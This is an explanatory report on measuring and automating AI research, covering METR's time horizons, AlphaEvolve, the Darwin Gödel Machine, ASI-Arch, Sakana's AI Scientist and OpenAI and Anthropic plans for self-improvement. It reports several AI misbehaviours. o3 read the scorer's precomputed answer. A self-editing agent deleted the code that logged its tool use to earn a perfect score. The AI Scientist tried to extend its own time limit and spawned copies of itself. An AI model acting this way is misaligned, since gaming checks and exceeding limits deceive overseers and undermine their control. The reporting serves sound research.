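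The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

(*t*_old − *t*_agent) / (*t*_old − *t*_new).

Zhao and colleagues found that agents using the reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. On average, the best of them recovered less than half of the improvement between the old record and the new one. If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one 8, for example, an agent that got the time down to 9 minutes would have recovered half. The agents had to carry out an idea that somebody had already shown to work, so the low scores pointed to weak engineering more than to a lack of ideas.

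The speedrun is now also used to compare agents and people directly. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, lists an April 2026 study that sorts the contest's improvements into human and agent contributions. METR has also used the contest to test an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains this as the budget at which an agent and a person cost the same for the same improvement, with agents cheaper below it and people cheaper above it. The measure expresses the crossing point from RE-Bench in money, which is closer to what a laboratory has to decide. The early results for agents were underwhelming.

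### How METR calculates a time horizon

Medals, rubric scores and recovered minutes can't be added together. METR's time horizon puts different tasks on one scale by asking how long each would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which covers more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

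1. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, with about the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours.
2. An agent attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may produce.
3. A program scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
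4. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length.
5. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is read off in the same way.

The curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon, and *β* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

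The figures in this example are invented:

| Time a skilled person needs | Runs | Successes | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 19 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The best fit has *β* close to 1 and *h* close to 4 hours. The 50% horizon is therefore about 4 hours, and the 80% horizon, which matters more to anyone who needs reliable work, is about 1 hour.

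The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works, and agents that succeed usually finish much sooner than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of solving every task of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

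The people in the comparison had about five years' experience on average but did not know the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A "two-hour task" would often take less time, perhaps much less, for someone who already knows the code.

### Running out of long tasks

METR (2026) released its current task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The new mix of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours, and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend since 2024 became steeper, with a doubling time of 89 days instead of 109.

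The benchmarks are weakest on long tasks, which are expensive to build. Paying several experts to spend days on each one costs even more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January collection and relied on estimates for the others. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that much longer ones were needed.

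The newest models were already at that limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end was about the same as the estimate for the best model of a few months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In January she had forecast a record of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was far too low.

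The upper end is so high because finding the task length at which success falls to one half requires tasks that the model often fails. If the agent in the invented example had solved 19 of 20 runs at every length, the data would fit a horizon of a hundred hours about as well as one of a thousand. Lee (2026) likewise argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a nearly solved set of tasks can show that a model is good but not how good. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

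The 80% horizon is shorter, so it stays within the range of well-tested tasks for longer as models improve. Readers commenting on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that recent models' 80% horizons were rising more slowly than their 50% horizons, and one suggested that noise had inflated the 50% figures. People also disagree about what either trend predicts about future AI.

### METR's update of November 2026

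On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a broader assessment of public models' abilities in work that could speed up AI research. Its full title includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR still measures difficulty by human working time but has added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It has also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, some of them scored by people.

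Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but models did poorly on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is the work its own researchers do, and its staff rated none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The failed evaluation designs are more informative about AI research than the philosophy grading. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth knowing and foreseeing how the test could mislead, which are large parts of research taste. But the standard was demanding, and METR's staff probably reject many of their own first ideas too. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals they find useful. Grading philosophy is further from a laboratory's daily work, though it also requires judging an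 argument without an answer key.

Training is a likely cause of the difference between the two kinds of task. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and the answer may never be clear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on them, and said much more work was needed.

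Such tests are also harder to run, because expert staff can read only a small number of proposals and may disagree about which are good, while a program can score thousands of runs overnight. METR therefore has to accept fewer and less certain measurements if it wants to test work that resembles research rather than a well-specified exercise.

### What a fixed task leaves out

In every test from MLE-bench to the speedrun, somebody has already made the most important choice, which is what to work on. The agent is told which model to speed up or which paper to reproduce, and the task implies that an answer exists. Researchers have to decide whether a question deserves a month of work, and they often learn at the end of the month that it didn't.

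These benchmarks also give unusually fast feedback. An agent in the NanoGPT speedrun can measure within minutes whether a change helped, and can try dozens of variations in a day. When developers pretrain a large model, a flaw that small tests missed may appear only weeks into the main run, which is far too slow for trial and error. None of these benchmarks measures how well an agent would plan if it had only one or two attempts.

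Computing power is also plentiful inside a test. METR writes, in a passage that Nathan Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, that few of its tasks require efficient use of a limited resource. In a laboratory, every experiment takes processors from another, so researchers have to decide what not to run. METR also acknowledged that its tasks involve no other agents and that few of them penalize mistakes severely. Witkin concludes from these and other faults, including a small and unrepresentative group of human testers, that METR's time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

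That goes too far for the question of engineering skill. Whatever the exact figures are, a model that can complete ten-hour programming tasks can do useful things that a model limited to ten-minute tasks cannot. Witkin's criticism is stronger against treating a horizon as the amount of ordinary work a model can do. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day of work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than on benchmarks.

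Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would reject. METR asked maintainers of software projects to judge agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which an agent repairs a fault in real code. All the solutions had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have refused to merge about half of them. The rejected solutions could still be useful, because a person could ask the agent to correct them.

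### Cheating

Reward hacking distorts scores on benchmarks as well as in training. When METR examined OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it found cheating in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench and in fewer than 1% of runs on its other main set of tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that the agents could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. For example, when asked to write a faster graphics program, o3 found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated and returned it, so the measured time included almost no computation.

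METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and several people review those that look suspicious. This is one reason measuring a single model takes at least one or two weeks. METR must then decide how to count the runs in which the model cheated, and that choice can change the result by more than the difference between two generations of models.

For example, suppose the invented agent from the earlier table, which solved 4 of its 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, got a passing score by cheating in another 8. If METR counts those 8 runs as failures, the table is unchanged and the horizon is about 4 hours. If METR leaves them out, the agent has solved 4 of 12 runs and the horizon rises to about 5 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the agent has solved 12 of 20 and the horizon rises to about 15 hours. Cheating on the longest tasks has such a large effect because those tasks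 determine where the curve comes down.

METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was treated. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust, and the last two are far above 16 hours, the point at which its measurements stop being reliable.

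Each way of counting cheated runs has a fault. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it did not do. Excluding them would be fair only if agents cheated equally often on tasks they could and could not solve, but they probably cheat more when they are stuck. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut first. For a laboratory that wants to hand over research, 11.3 hours is still the most useful of the three figures, because a faked result saves the laboratory no work.

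## Algorithms, architectures and papers produced by language models, 2025

Benchmark tasks usually have known answers. In 2025, researchers also published systems in which language models looked for new results: faster algorithms, better harnesses, new network architectures and whole research papers. Most of these systems used evolutionary search, with a language model writing the changes.

### AlphaEvolve

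Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system starts from a program that people have written and looks for versions that score better on a test that people have also written. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the method as a loop:

1. An engineer marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The program can be crude, but it has to be complete.
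2. AlphaEvolve draws one program from its store as the parent, and a few other good ones as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or papers.
4. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of old code and the new code to replace it.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the scoring function on the result.
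6. The new program goes into the store with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The store keeps good programs of different kinds so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. Two of Google's Gemini models write the edits, a faster one that supplies many suggestions and a stronger one that supplies fewer but better ones. Scoring can take seconds for a mathematical problem, but Novikov and colleagues could use about 100 hours of computing per candidate, which is enough to train a small model. Engineers can save time by running quick tests first. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, rewrote 10 to 20 lines at a time and needed millions.

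Novikov and colleagues tested what the evolutionary part contributes by giving the model the original program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes. The results on two mathematical problems were clearly worse. On one of them, using only a small model also gave worse results. The method therefore depends on both a capable model and building on earlier successes.

The best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications of single numbers, compared with 49 for the algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969. The method also works when the entries are complex numbers. It was found by a search program that AlphaEvolve produced through 15 successive changes. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and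 beat it on about 20%. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it made progress and advised on how to state them.

### What a faster kernel saves

Google also applied AlphaEvolve to the software and hardware used to train Gemini. One target was a kernel, a small program that performs a single operation on the processor, in this case multiplying large matrices. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the best tile size for each matrix shape. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the resulting rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

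These two figures together give the share of training time that the kernel used to take. Call it *f*. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per hour, its running time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. Then

*f* × 0.187 = 0.01, so *f* ≈ 5.3%.

If the 23% means that the kernel needs 23% less time, its share of training time, *f*, is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. The kernel therefore took roughly 4 to 5% of training time, though this estimate is loose because the 1% is rounded. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only 4 to 5%.

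A 1% saving is still worth having, since it would come to $1 million on a training run that cost $100 million. But it hardly speeds up the next round of improvement, because if a run takes 100 days, the next Gemini arrives only one day sooner. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, although Google's accounts of it differ. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve reduced several months of work on the kernel to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes the earlier effort as weeks.

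Another target was the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle wastes the idle half. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine. Let *c* be the job's processor needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other objectives. The last two terms add up to least when *c* equals *m*, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. If a job needs 20% of both on one machine, that machine scores −2.4. If it needs 10% of the free processors and 50% of the free memory on another, that one scores −5.8. Google tested the formula in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then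 introduced it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Engineers could read and debug it, which was one reason Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

AlphaEvolve made a small improvement to one of Google's future TPU processors by removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but software used later in Google's design process had independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, 32% faster in one configuration used to serve a model. Novikov and colleagues do not say how much this saves across the whole service.

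### AlphaEvolve outside the laboratory

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), two product managers at Google, announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. By then Google was using it regularly in TPU design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system found better rules for managing a cache, a store of recently used data, in two days instead of months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's, where the saving was 1%, but Google does not describe the code Klarna started with.

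Other groups have built open versions of the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among them. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, so the approach works without Google's software.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits only the programs that engineers give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a coding agent that edits its own harness. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. In practice nobody can prove that about an agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a coding benchmark.

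The search begins with a simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
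4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of being drawn as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 at first and 0.05 after nine offspring. That is about the same as the weight of an agent that solves 20% and has none. Weak agents therefore get a turn, and some of them turned out to be ancestors of the best one.

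After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, a harness built by humans, solved 51.0% of the same sample with the same model. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent made sensible engineering improvements to itself, which included letting its editor show selected lines and replace a single passage, trying again when its first solution was empty or changed only the tests, and writing several solutions for a model to choose from.

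The comparisons in the table separate the effect of self-improvement from that of the rest of the search. The Polyglot figures come from the smaller sample of tasks used during the search.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Only the newest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
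| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On SWE-bench, the starting agent raised the score by 19 points when it made every edit to its descendants. Letting the improved agents do the editing added another 11 points. Those 11 points are the evidence for compounding, since they come from better agents making better changes. The evidence is thin because full runs on SWE-bench are expensive to repeat. One took two weeks and cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the runs without an archive or without self-improvement. On Polyglot, where tests are cheaper, Zhang and colleagues ran the full method three times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the advantage there is probably not luck.

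Some of the gains carried over to other models. The harness found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench. But the Polyglot harness, which was scored with OpenAI's o3-mini during the search, raised the two Claude models by little more than one point each. It may have mostly compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

The search also produced reward hacking. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from inventing the output of tools they had never run, such as a record of passing tests. The scoring function looked for markers that the software recorded whenever an agent really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions were to leave them alone. The researchers discovered this by reading the code. In the main experiments, they also checked whether agents had written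 answers to particular tests into their code, which was a risk because o1 could see the hidden tests when it proposed improvements, but they found no sign of it.

The machine could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the weights of its models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script. Later systems such as Hyperagents have instead made the procedure for self-modification editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

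### ASI-Arch

In the ASI-Arch project, researchers led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to have language models design the network itself. The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and is now titled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

The project concerned linear attention. In a standard Transformer, attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead, and the work grows only in proportion to the length. ASI-Arch started from a design called DeltaNet, whose summary is a matrix *S*. Each token has a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v*, the content to store under that label. DeltaNet updates the summary by

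*S* ← *S* + β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ.

*Sk* is what the summary currently returns for the label, so the term in brackets is the error, and β sets how much of that error to correct.

In each round of the research, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 proposed a change to DeltaNet, wrote the code, trained the result, repaired failures and analysed the scores to guide the next attempt. They could consult about 150 notes that the project had drawn from roughly 100 papers. Each candidate's score averaged its improvement in training error, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's mark for qualities such as novelty and simplicity. The candidates then went through larger tests.

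| Weights | Training text | Architectures tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | The best gained 0.97 points on average |

About three quarters of all attempts outperformed DeltaNet in the smallest test, which suggests that DeltaNet was easy to beat at that size. The main claim rests on the largest models, among which the best new design averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Xu and colleagues correctly describe its gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are less than one percentage point.

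| Architecture, 1.3 billion weights | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best design gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search but only 0.25 on new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gains on new tests as evidence against overfitting, but the drop suggests that much of the advantage came from choosing designs that happened to do well on the original tests. Results on single tests also vary a lot. Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on a set of yes-or-no questions. That gap alone lowers Gated DeltaNet's overall average by 0.47 points, more than Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet.

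Speed matters too, because linear attention is meant to save computing. The five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the new designs got more processor time. With the same processor time, DeltaNet could have trained on between a fifth and a half more text, and nobody knows whether the new designs would still have outperformed it. Tests that give every model the same processor time could settle this.

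Scale is another reason for caution. Fifteen billion tokens is about 0.14% of the text used for SmolLM3, and the gains may shrink in larger models, as they did with Primer's wider layers. The human designs in the comparison are also dated. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares a machine-found design with newer rivals, including KDA and GDN2, again at about 1.3 billion weights, and reports an improvement after only 63 candidate evaluations. These rivals are a harder test than DeltaNet, but the experiment is still far below the scale of a commercial model.

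Most of the ideas in ASI-Arch came from human work. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each design component, it attributed 51.7% to the notes from papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to the model's own invention. Among the 105 successful designs, the share attributed to invention was 6.6%. Those designs relied mainly on known parts such as gates, which control how much of a signal passes, and convolutions. People also improve architectures by combining known parts, but a search that does this should be compared with random combinations of the same parts, for the reasons Li and Talwalkar gave in 2019. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve instead. Both systems used the same model and made 120 attempts, and 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts gave a usable design, against 8.3% of OpenEvolve's.

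### The AI Scientist

A program can measure the speed of a kernel or the error of a network, but not whether a research paper is worth reading. Sakana AI tried to automate the whole paper anyway. *The AI Scientist* (2024) came from a team that included Chris Lu, the first author of the DiscoPOP study. The system went through these steps:

1. A language model suggests research ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new.
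2. A coding agent changes an existing experiment, called a template, to test an idea.
3. The system runs the experiments and draws graphs of the results.
4. The language model writes a paper around them, with references.
5. Another call to a language model reviews the paper and scores it.

People wrote the templates, such as a script that trains a small language model. Each paper cost less than $15 in language model use, not counting the researchers' work on the templates or the time needed to check the result.

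*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, shows changes that the AI Scientist made to its own scripts. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its script kept starting new copies of itself.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) independently tested the first version. The experiments for five of its twelve ideas never ran, because the system could not fix its own coding errors and often returned to faulty versions of the code. Another experiment was supposed to compare four settings, numbered 2 to 5, of a method for testing models. The code used 2 every time, so the comparison was meaningless, but the system wrote up the results without detecting the error. It also made only small changes to the template in each round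 and presented some well-known techniques as new. A careful reader could catch such mistakes, but that reader's time would cost far more than the $15 or so spent generating a paper.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed the need for templates written by people. The first version followed one line of experiments and often planned only one step ahead. The second uses a tree search, in which it writes and runs several versions of an experiment, drops or repairs the ones that fail, and develops the best further. A manager program moves the work from a first working experiment to tuning, then to the main experiments, and finally to tests that remove one component at a time. Running the experiments and writing the paper cost roughly $20 to $25.

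Sakana AI tested this version on human reviewers. With the organisers' agreement, it submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop invited papers on ideas that had not worked as hoped, and its reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One of the three papers, about a training technique that had failed to improve generalisation, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 was above the level needed for acceptance. Sakana AI then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

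This was a real success, because the reviewers did not know which papers a machine had written. But the standard for acceptance was low, since workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and this one welcomed negative results. People had also picked the three papers from a larger number that the system produced, and only one reached the acceptance level. Sakana AI's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, and they found mistakes in the references. The result shows that the system can sometimes write a paper that passes a light review, but not how often, which a laboratory would need to know before relying on it. The team described its work again in 2026, in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

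### What people fixed in advance

The four systems differ most in how much people had to settle before the search began.

| System | What people fixed | What the models supplied | What judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The problem, a starting program and the parts that could change | Edits to the program | A scoring program, with expert checks for some results |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The underlying models, the benchmark and the rules of the archive | Changes to the agent's harness | The share of coding tasks solved |
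| ASI-Arch | Linear attention as the subject, DeltaNet as the baseline, the notes and the score | Architectures and their code | Training error, benchmarks and a language model's mark |
| AI Scientist, second version | A broad topic and the stages of a project | Ideas, experiments and papers | A language model's review, then human reviewers |

AlphaEvolve had the tightest limits and is the only one of the four with results in wide industrial use, partly because Google could test a kernel or scheduling rule thoroughly and put it straight into software it already ran. The AI Scientist had the most freedom, and its output was the hardest to judge. The comparison is imperfect because the systems used different models and budgets, but bad work is harder to reject when a system has no fixed goal.

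Setting the goal can take a lot of research. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it had set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding constraints they had not stated and scores that would lead the search to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a first version of a scoring function may take an afternoon to write, but its loopholes may show up only once the search has exploited them.

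Some of this preparation can be automated. Xu and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 collect the notes on earlier research for ASI-Arch. Over a short run of 120 results, the search did about as well with those notes (best score 2.55) as with the original ones (2.52). The researchers still chose linear attention as the subject and DeltaNet as the design to beat.

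## Developers and startups that set out to automate AI research, from late 2025

In the 2025 projects, researchers picked a problem and language models searched for solutions. From late 2025, several developers said publicly that they wanted models to do much more of the research, or that models were already helping to build their successors. OpenAI gave target dates, while Anthropic described where the trend could lead without announcing a target. Google's executives applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to work already under way, and investors put large sums into startups with similar goals. These organisations often use the same words for different things.

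### OpenAI's two dates

OpenAI announced its goals for automating AI research in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. He also warned that OpenAI might fail completely at these goals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

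Altman chose this target partly to avoid arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as preferring to build an automated researcher and define what that means, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". Researchers have never agreed on what counts as AGI. An automated researcher is a narrower idea, but it also needs a definition before anyone can check whether it exists.

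The Information called automated AI research a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and said the most striking part of the livestream was the precise dates.

OpenAI was also preparing to raise a lot of money. It had just converted to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, this freed it from limits in its old non-profit charter and opened new ways to raise capital. The $1.4 trillion that Altman planned to spend on computing would serve ChatGPT's users as well as automated research. The research plan depends on a great deal of computing power, because an automated researcher needs processors both to run the agents and to carry out the experiments they propose.

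By March 2026, OpenAI was organising its research around this goal. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the company called it the "North Star" for its next few years. The effort combined work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, pictured "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that could work indefinitely and stay coherent as people do. The version planned for 2028 would consist of many agents.

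### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI defined the intern in September 2026, when it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built one. The intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still chooses the task, and the definition doesn't require the system to identify questions worth studying. For example, a researcher might ask whether the learning rate should decline over the last 10% or the last 20% of a training run. The intern would write the code, train some small models both ways and report which did better.

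The automated researcher is harder to define. In the livestream, Pachocki said it was not to be confused with "a human who researches AI", which the job title could also describe. ARY News quotes him describing a system that could deliver on large research projects autonomously. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* likewise describes a fully autonomous researcher that runs independent projects, while the intern was supposed to speed up human scientists' work.

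By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its automated researcher as a system that would work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

These descriptions are compatible if a system can run a project alone for weeks while people supervise the program as a whole, but they set different standards. For example, if agents chose, ran and wrote up each experiment, but a person had to approve or reject every result before the next experiment started, the arrangement would fit the September wording but would hardly count as fully autonomous. OpenAI's September report doesn't specify how large a project the system must complete, how often it must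 succeed or how much supervision is allowed. Unless the company specifies these before March 2028, it will be able to declare the goal met by criteria it chooses afterwards.

### Whether OpenAI wants full self-improvement

OpenAI gives several reasons for building an automated researcher. It expects such a system to make advanced AI cheaper, and it argues that a system able to do AI research could also do safety research. It also wants more capable AI to protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents.

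OpenAI is more cautious about how far the process should go. In November 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* left open whether the whole field should slow down as it neared systems capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a September 2026 report, the company wrote that its reasons for automating research did not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Yet in the same report it called progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission.

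Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates OpenAI's second report to 18 November 2026. In the report, OpenAI wrote that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI".

That disclaimer covers only full RSI, and it does not rule out pursuing full RSI in the future. The November report defines RSI as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. By that definition, anyone building an automated AI researcher is pursuing RSI, and OpenAI has not dropped its 2028 goal.

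Pachocki gave his own view in an essay, "An Alien Mind", published the same day as the September report. According to Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, he strongly expects current progress to lead to RSI, with systems that increasingly "drive their own development". He wants the industry to decide deliberately how to manage this, combining stronger oversight with slower development where necessary. He thinks the main difficulty is keeping people involved in the continued improvement, rather than automating research in the first place.

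Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn finds this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't quite circular if other developers or governments would build dangerous systems anyway, because defenders would then need something comparable. But it depends heavily on that assumption, and the need to hurry would be much weaker if the leading developers could all be held to the same pace.

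### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic has not published dates like OpenAI's. Its fullest statement is *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* covered it on 4 June 2026. The essay describes how Anthropic is deliberately handing a growing share of AI development to Claude, but it presents full self-improvement as a possibility, not as a goal. Axios quotes Clark's prediction that AI systems could "in the near future" become able to design, build and train more capable successors on their own.

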